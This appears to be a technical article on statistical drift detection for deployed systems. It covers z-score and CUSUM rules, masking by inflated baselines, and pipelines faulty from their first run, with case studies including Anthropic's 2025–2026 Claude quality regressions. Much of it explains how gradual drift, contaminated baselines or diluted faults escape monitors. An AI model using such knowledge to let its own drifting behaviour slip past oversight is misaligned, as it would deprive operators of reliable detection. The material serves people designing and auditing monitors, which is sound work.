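Outside simulations, operators often set a threshold once and keep it for months. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, imitated this practice with cloud computing logs. They tested four kinds of neural network and a simpler method called isolation forest. They fitted each detector and its threshold to the first 70% of a record, then ran the detector unchanged on the rest. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, but false alarms can push the score far below zero.

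Two records of the same type, each with 2,283 metrics, show how much drift in the data can affect anomaly detection. In the first, later readings were about as far from the training average as earlier ones, and a neural network scored 94.77. In the second, the readings moved steadily away from the training average, even when nothing was wrong. The same kind of network also found labelled anomalies in this record, but it raised so many false alarms that it scored −158.57.

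Islam and Miranskyy conclude that after such a shift no single static threshold can separate normal from abnormal readings with any detector, but their own results don't quite support this. On the group of records that includes the second one, the neural networks scored between −3,235 and −8,292, while isolation forest scored +47.35, even though it had also learned its threshold from old data. Isolation forest reacts less when all the metrics move smoothly together, so what is measured matters as well as the threshold.

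A smooth climb in error alone also can't explain the networks' false alarms, so the error must have risen in bursts. Islam and Miranskyy compared the recent average of each network's error with the mean and standard deviation of a longer moving window, then converted the resulting z-score to a probability. A steady climb gives a z-score of at most 1.73, or a probability of 0.958, which is below the thresholds of 0.973 to 0.999 they report for these records. None of this involves language models, and the faults in these records were injected on purpose. In the benchmark's 117,000-metric log from IBM's live cloud service, no detector scored above zero.

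### Rolling and frozen references for agent behaviour

Fernandez's simulation, which compared a rolling reference with a frozen one, covered two kinds of drift besides the move towards riskier tools. In one, the agent's delegation chains grew from one level to five while its choice of tools hardly changed. In the other, a change of context altered its mix of tools. Each run had 300 steps, and the first 50 served as the frozen reference.

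| Drift | Rolling reference, peak | Rolling reference, final | Frozen reference, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier tools | 0.388 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Longer delegation chains | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.389 |
| Changed context | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.213 |

The rolling score fell from its peak in all three runs, as expected with masking, but in two of them it still ended above the frozen score. The rolling score is the difference between the agent's recent mix of tools and its past mix. The frozen score combines this difference (weighted 40%) with a risk rating of the tools (35%) and the length of the delegation chain (25%). Because the scores measure different things, they can be compared over time within each column but not between columns.

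The delegation run also gives an idea of how noisy the rolling score is. The agent's mix of tools stayed near its starting point, yet the score peaked at 0.227. Thirty steps spread over six tools are a small sample. The drop from 0.227 to 0.201 is therefore probably noise, and the drop from 0.334 to 0.295 may be too. Only the fall of 0.118 in the first run looks large enough to show the reference adapting.

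The evidence for the frozen reference is stronger. Its score for the first kind of drift crossed the alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256 of 300. When Fernandez ran the same drift over 1,000 steps, the score crossed the threshold at step 794. The agent had completed about four fifths of the change in both cases, so spreading the drift over more steps didn't hide it. In a separate test with six seeds, the alarm came an average of 126 steps after the drift began, with a standard deviation of 8. That test used a program with preset probabilities, not a language model, to choose the tools.

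### A worked series

The remedies are easiest to compare on one list of readings. Suppose the constructed month of refusal rates, with its mean of 2.00% and standard deviation of 0.099, is followed by another month in which the underlying rate climbs by 0.01 points a day. The daily scatter is the same as before, in a different order. The thirty new readings are:

1.98, 2.10, 2.08, 1.92, 2.09, 2.00, 2.21, 2.07, 2.00, 2.12,
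2.21, 2.12, 1.97, 2.17, 2.08, 2.23, 2.13, 2.27, 2.09, 1.99,
2.19, 2.43, 2.39, 2.25, 2.20, 2.38, 2.19, 2.14, 2.35, 2.30

A z-score rule with a moving thirty-day baseline flags only day 22, when the reading is unusually high and the baseline is still partly flat. An operator would probably take this for a one-day spike. By day 31 the whole window falls within the climb, and the limit has risen from 2.30 to 2.55. The expected reading that day is 2.31, with a score of 1.17.

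The simplest remedy is to keep the first month as a fixed reference, so that the z-score limit stays at 2.30. The first alarm still comes on day 22, but more follow on days 23, 26, 29 and (barely) 30, and soon afterwards on nearly every day. With this slope and random scatter, the rule has an even chance of raising its first alarm by day 19.

### Adding up small deviations

A frozen z-score rule judges each day separately, so it ignores the fact that most readings from day 7 onwards are a little too high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses this information. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It converts every reading to a z-score using the frozen mean and standard deviation, and updates a running sum:

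new C = max(0, old C + z − k)

Subtracting the allowance k, usually 0.5, every day keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h, usually 5. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects declines.

In the worked series, the upper sum is zero on day 6 and then develops as follows:

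| Day | Refusal rate | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.21 | 2.12 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| 11 | 2.21 | 2.12 | 3.66 |
| 12 | 2.12 | 1.21 | 4.37 |
| 13 | 1.97 | −0.30 | 3.57 |
| 14 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 4.79 |
| 15 | 2.08 | 0.81 | 5.09 |

The alarm goes off on day 15, a week before the frozen z-score rule's first alarm. No reading up to and including that day is more than 2.12 standard deviations from the mean.

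The CUSUM gives this earlier alarm without raising more false alarms than the z-score rule. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 when both sums are running. The z-score rule with k = 3 averages 370. The CUSUM takes about ten readings on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, and the z-score rule takes about 44.

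*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies CUSUM alarms to language-model agents. Its detector adds up how surprising each logged reading is compared with a frozen set of healthy runs.

The CUSUM barely responds to lasting changes smaller than k, because the allowance cancels them out. It is also sensitive to small errors in the reference, because it adds the same error every day. A mean calculated from thirty readings is typically off by 1 / √30 = 0.18 standard deviations. If it is too low by that amount, the upper sum gives a false alarm about every 220 readings instead of every 930. A CUSUM therefore needs a longer reference period than a z-score rule, which is more likely to include some of the change that operators are looking for.

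A CUSUM can't distinguish a fault from legitimate learning either. Helm and colleagues point out that with a fixed reference it adds up harmless drift and raises the same false alarms as fixed limits. With a moving reference, a lasting jump stops adding to the sum once the whole window comes after it, but the readings in a continuing climb keep scoring above zero. In the worked series, the expected score settles at about 1.16 once the window lies inside the climb. The z-score rule ignores a score of 1.16, but a CUSUM of the same scores gains about 0.66 a day and would reach 5 in roughly eight days. Adding up moving z-scores therefore uses some of the information that the z-score rule discards, although it would still miss a sufficiently gentle climb.

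### A spread that ignores the climb

An operator who needs a moving baseline can also change how the monitor measures spread. The ordinary standard deviation uses distances from the mean, which a climb stretches. Differences between neighbouring readings contain only one day's worth of climb. Minitab's *Estimate process variation with individuals data*, a page from a statistics software company, describes an estimate based on them. Square the difference between each reading and the one before, take the mean of the squares, and divide by two:

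s² = ((x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²) / (2(n − 1))

The average squared difference is halved because each difference contains the scatter of two readings. If the scatter has variance σ² and the level rises by an amount a per reading, the average squared difference is 2σ² + a², so the estimate is σ² + a² / 2. The ordinary variance over a window of n readings averages σ² + a²n(n + 1) / 12, which grows with the length of the window.

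In the worked series, the ordinary standard deviation rises from 0.099 in the flat month to 0.132 in the climbing one. The estimate from successive differences is 0.100 for the climbing month, and removing the climb from those readings would leave it at 0.100 to three decimal places.

With this spread, a climb without scatter scores (n + 1) / √2, or 21.9 for a window of thirty. The slope still cancels out, but the score is now far above 3. On real readings, the score depends on how steep the climb is compared with the scatter, as it should. For the worked series, the score is 1.55 on day 31, because the series climbs only 1.55 standard deviations in half a window. The operator would need a window of about sixty days for the expected reading to cross the limit.

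Estimating variance from successive differences corrects the masking caused by a gradual climb, but not the masking caused by isolated spikes. Each bad day between two healthy ones produces two large differences, which inflate the estimate slightly more than the bad day inflates the ordinary variance. If isolated, very bad days make up a tenth of a long baseline window, each scores 2.85, compared with 3 under the ordinary standard deviation.

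Minitab describes comparing the two estimates as a test of whether the order of the readings is random. If it is, the ratio of the difference-based variance to the ordinary variance should be close to 1. For thirty normally distributed readings, the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.18. The climbing month has a ratio of 0.57, and random readings would give a ratio this low less than 1% of the time. An operator could therefore have noticed the climb at the end of the month from the moving window, without a frozen reference.

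### When one high day follows another

A low ratio can also have a harmless cause. In many logs, a high reading tends to be followed by another, for instance because a client with unusual requests stays active for several days. This is called autocorrelation. A common model makes each deviation from the mean equal to ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise, so the readings are independent when ρ = 0.

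When neighbouring readings resemble each other, successive differences are smaller, and the variance estimated from them shrinks to (1 − ρ)σ², where σ² is the true variance and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. With ρ = 0.5, a limit set at 3 estimated standard deviations is only 2.12 true standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 3.4%. With daily readings, that is about one false alarm a month instead of one a year.

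Positive autocorrelation makes the CUSUM raise more false alarms, because high readings arrive in clusters and the sum doesn't have time to fall between them. The variance of a long sum is about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent readings, which is three times as large when ρ = 0.5. Treating the sum as a random walk with this variance gives a rough estimate of at most a few dozen readings between false alarms on average, down from 465. Negative autocorrelation, where high and low readings alternate, makes false alarms rarer.

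The operator can raise h to compensate, but this delays detection. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* provides tables for choosing the settings for data that follow this model, including readings with measurement error. To use them, the operator must first estimate ρ, and a slow climb looks like autocorrelation. The ratio of 0.57 in the climbing month corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4, although the daily scatter in that month is almost independent. Someone who estimated ρ from this month would widen the limits to allow for a correlation that doesn't exist, and the wider limits would mask the climb.

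### Drifting sensors on simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured how slow a drift has to be before detectors miss it. The agents were programs that had learned by trial and error to control four simulated walking robots. For each robot, Hong trained a neural network to predict the next sensor readings and monitored the network's prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an artificial error to the velocity sensors that grew by a fixed amount ε at every step, for up to 700 steps. Hong tested 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each condition.

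Hong compared three kinds of detector:

- a z-score rule on a smoothed prediction error, which required several consecutive steps above the threshold in most versions;
- a rule that looked for a rise in the variance of the error over 50 steps;
- a percentile rule, which flagged errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the normal steps.

All three went from detecting almost nothing to detecting almost everything within a narrow range of ε. This threshold in ε depended on the settings, and ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 for the z-score rule. Hong fitted a power law to these thresholds and found that doubling the required z-score raised the slowest detectable drift by about 35% for one robot and about 155% for another, a difference Hong attributes to heavier tails in the second robot's prediction errors.

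The detectors missed slower drift because it was still too small at the end of the episode. A drift of 0.0003 per step adds up to 0.21 after 700 steps. Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation, but this was not masking, because the z-score and percentile rules used the 300 normal steps as their baseline, and those contained no drift. In a longer episode the same drift would keep growing, so the thresholds for detectable drift depend partly on episode length. With a moving baseline, the detectors would miss some climbs however long they lasted.

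No detector flagged a sensor error that rose and fell in a regular wave of 100 steps, even at the largest size. Hong's explanation is that the positive and negative halves cancel out. This can't be the whole reason, because the prediction error is squared and the percentile rule was applied to individual values. A slow wave changes little between steps, so the network's input and the reading it predicts are off by nearly the same amount, which may leave the prediction error almost unchanged. If so, the lesson for other logs is to check that the monitored quantity responds to the fault at all.

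In the same study, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without any drift. Hong says that CUSUM assumes a stable noise process, while the prediction error keeps changing by itself, and concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to this kind of reading. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the paper doesn't give CUSUM's settings or report an attempt to adjust them for autocorrelation. The z-score rule also had trouble with noisy readings. On one robot, its false-positive rates ranged from 12% to 44% when there was practically no drift.

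For another robot, the main problem was detection speed. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. This robot was unstable anyway and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift. All these results come from simulated robots with artificial sensor errors, so the thresholds don't carry over to language models.

### Sequential change detection for language models

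The z-score rule and CUSUM both belong to a wider family of methods called sequential change detection. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes using this family to monitor deployed language models. Every completed interaction yields a score Z, for example whether the model refused or how well calibrated its answer was. The alarm time is

τ = the first t for which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

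where W is any statistic calculated from the scores so far, and b is a threshold. If W is the latest z-score, this is the z-score rule. If W is the running sum C, it is a CUSUM. A good procedure has a long average wait for a false alarm and a short delay after a real change, and raising b lengthens both.

The simplest theory assumes that the scores are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. Xie argues that this doesn't suit language models, because users react to earlier answers, the retrieved documents change, and tool results feed into later prompts. The monitor should therefore look for a change in how each score depends on the past, and choose b accordingly. Xie also suggests that an alarm should trigger recalibration, an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of a feature. Any accuracy guarantee calculated before the change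 may have to be withdrawn and rebuilt. The article is a discussion piece without experiments, so it doesn't estimate the delays on real logs.

Setting b is the hard part in practice. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), classical CUSUM methods often derive their threshold from a known or very simple distribution of the data before the change, which is impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI. The alternative is to build the CUSUM from bets, as in the e-process that did well in Li's comparison. At each step the monitor places a bet whose average payoff L is at most 1 while nothing has changed, and updates

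new M = L × max(1, old M)

Taking logarithms turns this into the CUSUM formula, with log L in place of z − k. Setting the alarm at M = 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings between false alarms, without assuming a bell curve. The guarantee requires the average payoff, given everything that came before, to stay at or below 1, so the designer still has to define "no change" correctly. If the agent's refusal rate drifts harmlessly from 2.0% to 2.1%, bets against a rate of 2.0% will eventually win enough to trigger an alarm.

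None of these methods can make up for too few readings. In the 100-turn conversations of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns when the models had the full conversation in context. The study's main monitor averaged the last twenty available readings, so most of the decline was over by the time it produced its first average. Other readings gave little warning, since the answers' consistency and logical coherence fell far less than their accuracy, and their similarity to one another rose. The study concludes that the monitors it tested could detect only very large drops within a single conversation, and recommends monitoring across many conversations instead.

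## An agent pipeline that was faulty from its first run

A frozen reference helps only if the system was working properly when the operator recorded it. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitors on a pipeline that had never worked properly, so every run that could have served as a baseline contained the same faults.

### The pipeline and its monitors

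The pipeline does the part of a financial audit that looks for debts a company should have recorded before the end of its financial year. In each run it receives ten related documents from a fictional manufacturer, such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping documents and bank statements. It identifies each document's type, extracts the important fields, compares the documents and reports any problems.

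Two connections between these steps were missing. The pipeline identified each document's type but did not pass it to the extractor, which looked for invoice fields in every document, even a bank statement. The step that compares documents received no other documents to compare and returned "pass" every time. The pipeline never reported a problem with any document. Boston and colleagues knew about both defects beforehand and wanted to test their monitors on an immature system.

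They generated documents for 120 companies. Every company had a clean set, and 100 also had a set with one planted error, for a total of 220 runs. There were five kinds of error: wrong totals, wrong unit prices, quantities that differed between documents, vendor details that differed between documents, and dates that did not fit the audit period. Each kind came in four levels of difficulty, with five examples per level.

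Eight monitors then analysed the logs. Some applied fixed rules and others used z-scores, mostly with a threshold of 2. Together they produced 10,453 findings, of which 176 came from z-scores. The table shows the main monitors, with the standard deviation after each mean. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Type of monitor | What it checked | Runs with a finding | Findings per run | CV |
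|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within runs | Whether extracted values had support in the document | 100% | 45.7 ± 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Across runs | Completeness of extraction, and time spent in each stage | 41% | 0.44 ± 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Structural | Whether the pipeline processed every declared document | 100% | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.00 |

### Why the planted errors did not show

Boston and colleagues expected variance to separate the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because an agent that catches a problem in some runs and misses it in others produces variable readings, even if its average looks good. But across the 100 companies with both versions, they could not tell the two groups apart by the monitors' findings.

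In their explanation, the missing connections made the pipeline fail in the same way whatever the documents contained. The extractor produced dozens of unsupported values whether or not an invoice total was wrong. The comparison step could not detect that two documents gave different quantities, because it never received two documents together.

This explanation is right about the comparison step, but the experiment doesn't show how much the monitors would have detected in a healthy pipeline, because Boston and colleagues did not repair the pipeline and repeat the runs. An extractor can read an invoice with a wrong total just as completely and quickly as a correct one, so monitors of completeness and timing might have missed many of the errors anyway. The paper also gives no separate figures for the clean runs and the runs with errors. Boston and colleagues hypothesize that after a repair,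 unsupported values will drop to near zero and completeness will become the main signal of missed errors.

### What the three coefficients mean

The extractor failed almost identically in every run (CV = 0.02). A fault that depended on the content of the documents would probably have varied more.

Boston and colleagues interpret the 1.25 as a sign that the missing connections had unpredictable consequences in some runs. Most of it follows from how rarely the monitors fired, however. If a monitor produces exactly one finding in a share q of runs and none in the others, its CV is

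√((1 − q) / q)

which is 1.20 for q = 41%. A stricter threshold would make findings rarer and raise the CV without any change in the pipeline.

The CV of 0.00 came from a mistake in the test setup. The simulator counted hidden files created by macOS as documents, so it declared twenty documents per run when there were ten. The monitor correctly reported the discrepancy in all 220 runs, but the pipeline had not lost any documents. An operator can infer from a low CV that something happens consistently, but not whether the cause is a defect in the pipeline or in the monitoring.

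### A spread that is too small

The limits here were narrow, whereas masking by inflated variance widens them. A z-score rule with k = 3 on the number of unsupported values would have flagged any run with 49 or more, only about three above the average. Across a hundred pairs of runs, even an average difference of half a finding would have been noticeable. The planted errors evidently changed the count by less than that, so no choice of threshold or measure of spread would have revealed them.

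Any rule that learns what is normal from these runs will also miss the defect itself. A run with 46 unsupported values scores 0.3, which looks healthy. All of the runs are contaminated, and the MAD rule's limit is 50%.

No similar rule can do better. Suppose a fault adds the same amount c to every reading ever logged. The mean, median and quartiles all rise by c, while the standard deviation, IQR and MAD stay the same. When a rule subtracts the centre from a reading, c cancels out, so the rule raises exactly the alarms it would have raised without the fault.

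The repair, however, would look like an anomaly. If the baseline contains all completed runs and the count falls from 45.7 to zero, a two-sided z-score rule flags the first 25 healthy runs. The MAD rule flags the first 220, because it treats healthy runs as outliers until they make up half of the baseline.

The pipeline's monitors were also subject to ordinary masking. Boston and colleagues guarded against some of it by leaving each run out of the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. Within a run, however, they compared each document with a group that included it, so two equally bad documents out of ten could score at most 1.90, below the threshold of 2. One efficiency monitor had a threshold of 3, which no document in a group of ten can exceed, and it produced no findings in 220 runs.

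### What outside knowledge adds

Davies and Gather (2005) prove in *Breakdown and Groups* that the breakdown point cannot exceed 50% for any estimate of the centre that moves by c whenever all the readings move by c. The mean and the median both have this property, called translation equivariance.

The proof doesn't apply when the operator already knows roughly where the readings should be. Davies and Gather point out that knowing the possible range of the centre can raise the breakdown point to 100%. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a limit set without using the data also has a breakdown point of 100%, since no amount of bad data can move it. But if the operator sets that limit in the wrong place, it will give wrong answers however clean the data are.

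A few verified readings can also help. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a minority of the readings are good. Their method produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. The number of verified readings needed to identify an accurate one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the method needs some good readings among the untrusted ones. A pipeline that has always been faulty has none, so the verified readings alone have to reveal the fault.

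### Fixed specifications

Manufacturers have long treated whether a process is stable and whether its output is acceptable as separate questions. Prins explains in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6* that statistical process control compares today's output with earlier output to check that the process has not degraded. A process that was bad from the start can pass this test indefinitely.

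The handbook's page *What is Process Capability?* measures acceptability with an index that compares the output with specification limits:

C_pk = the smaller of (U − m) / 3s and (m − L) / 3s

Here U and L are the upper and lower specification limits, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. In NIST's example the limits are 8 and 20, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 2, so the index is 0.67, below the desired minimum of 1. A z-score rule would accept any reading between 10 and 22, so a reading of 21 would raise no alarm although it is above the upper specification limit. If the specification for the audit pipeline allowed one unsupported value per run, its index would be (1 − 45.7) / 3 = −14.9, and a negative index means that the mean is outside the specification.

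The monitor that found the extractor's defect applied a fixed rule to each value and did not need a healthy run for comparison. But all 10,057 of its findings were individually minor, so the triage system, which decided which findings people should see, sent them to automatic tracking. It sent 243 findings to people, 220 of them from the hidden macOS files. Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in work for analysts, but it also means nobody would have received an alert about the extractor. An operator could avoid this by grouping identical findings and sending a person one alert for any problem that appears in nearly every run.

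Some specifications follow from logic, so a monitor can check them without knowing the correct answer. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, used one to catch database services that ignore part of a request but report success. Suppose an agent requests the number of human liver samples, and the service ignores "liver" and returns the count of all human samples, 120. The monitor then sends two more queries, one for the number of human samples that are not from the liver and one for the total number of human samples. The service ignores the condition again and returns 120 both times. The liver and non-liver counts should add up to the total, but they add up to 240, so at least one answer must be wrong.

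In tests with seven language models, agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with such faults. This fell to 1.7% when the software running the agent's tool calls withheld every result that failed a logical check, mostly because the agents then said that they could not determine the count. Checks learned from clean responses hardly helped, because a wrong count looks like any other number. They raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with faults and 6.2% of those without. The logical checks cannot detect a fault that leaves the sums consistent.

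### Reference cases with known answers

The planted errors in the audit documents can also test the pipeline. If a working pipeline catches 90% of easy errors, it misses three in a row only one time in a thousand. Three planted errors would therefore have been enough to show that this pipeline was broken.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a similar fault in a real system, exposed by comparison with reference results. An engineer ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. In a test of about 4,000 requests, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Few requests failed visibly, and 3,705 ended normally without a tool call. A baseline recorded that day would have treated about five successful tool calls per hundred requests as normal, when the proper figure was 32.

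The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped the setting that marks where the model's answer should begin. For security reasons, vLLM passed the model's prompt template only the settings that the template listed by name. After this and two smaller problems were resolved, about a thousand tool calls succeeded (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 were still invalid.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests that Moonshot now publishes for anyone who runs its models. The tests first check that the service enforces the right settings, then compare its benchmark scores with official ones, such as 98.4 on the mathematics test AIME 2025. Moonshot developed them after finding widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so it suits a check before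 launch better than hourly monitoring.

For document pipelines, it is often hard to get correct answers to test against. *The Checking Problem* (2026) describes a program that chooses the values first and then writes a document around them, so nobody has to read the document to produce an answer key. These documents are cleaner than real ones, with no scanning marks or displaced tables, so a pipeline that passes tests on them may still fail on real files.

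### Checking that each step receives its input

Checking what each step received would have been the quickest way to detect the audit pipeline's defects. The first run would have violated a rule that the comparison step must receive at least one other document, and a rule that the extractor must receive the document's type.

Missing inputs are a known problem in agent software. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) attributes 10 of 24 context-handling faults to information that did not reach the right step or leaked into the wrong one. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user whose agent handed over a task before the software had added the user's message to the chat history. The receiving agent never saw the message and returned nothing.

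Such checks can also be faulty from their first run. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system with 827 automatic checks. For months, 67 of them passed only because a mismatched configuration field name kept them from running any code. Since they had always passed, a baseline built from their history would not have revealed the fault. Wu discovered it by deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to detect, and the check still passed. Wu also estimates that people reading the system's output were the first to notice about 70% of its silent failures. The estimate comes from 22 incidents in one system, but reading a sample of outputs takes little effort and requires no baseline.

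### Defects that appear only under some conditions

Boston and colleagues limit their conclusion to defects that affect every run in the same way, whatever the documents contain. This excludes, for example, a context window that cuts off only long documents and a tool call that fails only for certain inputs. They expect, but did not test, that such defects would hide task-level errors only partly, because the monitors could still detect errors in the documents that the defect doesn't affect.

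A partial defect also leaves some healthy readings for comparison, so the limits for ordinary contamination apply again. If 8% of documents are too long and lose their endings, a z-score rule on all documents can still flag them when the damage is severe enough. At 30% it can't, but the MAD rule can. Separate baselines for short and long documents often help with skewed readings, but here they would make the defect harder to detect, because every long document would be compared only with others that had also lost their endings.

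Reference cases reveal a partial defect only if they include the conditions that cause it. Moonshot's tests use long mathematical answers because these reveal memory errors and losses of numerical precision that don't show up in short answers.

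## The Claude quality regressions of 2025 and 2026

Partial defects of this kind degraded some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude models twice. The causes were three bugs in the company's servers in August and September 2025, and three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic had found all the causes, and the company's reports on the two incidents give enough detail to ask whether masking was to blame for the delay.

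### Three serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic described the first incident in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Bug | Models affected | Start | Fix | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, rollout complete by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | none |
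| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | none |

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests there, and the share peaked on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The bug was much rarer on other companies' platforms. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

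The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for Google's chips. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 hid this fault until engineers removed the workaround in August.

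According to Anthropic's postmortem, early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not show the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic thanked users on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

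Anthropic dealt with one part of the problem much faster. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until engineers rolled back an update to the serving software. The dates match those of the corrupted output bug, but on Sonnet 4 that bug lasted another five days.

### Three product changes in 2026

The second incident affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces it to three changes.

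On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April because of this feedback. It had measured the loss beforehand but misjudged how much users would mind, so no monitor had failed.

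On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had chosen its approach. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use had not caught the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the related repositories to Claude Opus 4.7 for review, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

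On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

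Fortune (2026) had already reported on 14 April that many developers found Claude worse at following instructions and at complex work. Anthropic had begun looking into such reports in early March, but says they were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

### Whether masking caused the delay

Masking requires anomalies in the baseline. The routing bug was new on 5 August 2025, so it could not yet have widened any monitor's limits.

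By 29 August, a z-score rule could have detected the bug, because the early phase was too mild to mask the later one. This assumes that every misrouted answer failed, that the failure rate was otherwise constant, and that the rule used the previous thirty days as its baseline. The baseline would then contain 24 days with a failure rate 0.8 percentage points above normal and six normal days. Its mean would be 0.64 points above normal and its standard deviation 0.33 points, which puts the limit at 1.6 points above normal. In the worst hour, the failure rate would have been 16 points above normal, ten times the limit.

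People also noticed the later phase. McAllister writes that negative reports spiked on 29 August, but that Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with its recent infrastructure changes. From that day on, the delay came from diagnosing the problem.

Masking is most plausible in the number of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that there had already been capacity and reliability problems "throughout much of July and August". Complaints about those problems could have raised and widened the range that seemed normal. In the same way, complaints about the effort setting in March 2026 could have hidden the first complaints about lost reasoning. But no published data from either incident show that an inflated baseline prevented an alert. Anthropic has published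 no complaint counts and doesn't say that it applied any statistical rule to them.

The evidence points to two other causes, noise and dilution. User feedback varies a lot even when nothing is wrong, and a fault that affects a small share of requests barely moves a figure calculated from all of them. Anthropic says each of the 2026 changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

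### How an average hides a bad minority

Suppose a grader gives every answer a quality score, and healthy scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest possible score is about −3. A fault then lowers a share p of the scores to that minimum, whatever they would have been otherwise.

The failed answers lower the median score, just as high anomalies raise the median of a baseline. If a share p of answers fail, the new median is the (0.5 − p) / (1 − p) quantile of the healthy scores. For p = 16%, this is the 40.5th percentile, only 0.24 standard deviations below the old median. For p = 0.8%, the median falls by 0.01 standard deviations.

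| Reading | No fault | 0.8% of answers fail | 16% of answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| Mean score | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.48 |
| 5th percentile | −1.64 | −1.72 | −3.00 |
| Share of answers below −2.5 | 0.62% | 1.42% | 16.5% |

The last row is a failure rate. A fault in 0.8% of answers more than doubles it but hardly changes the mean or the median.

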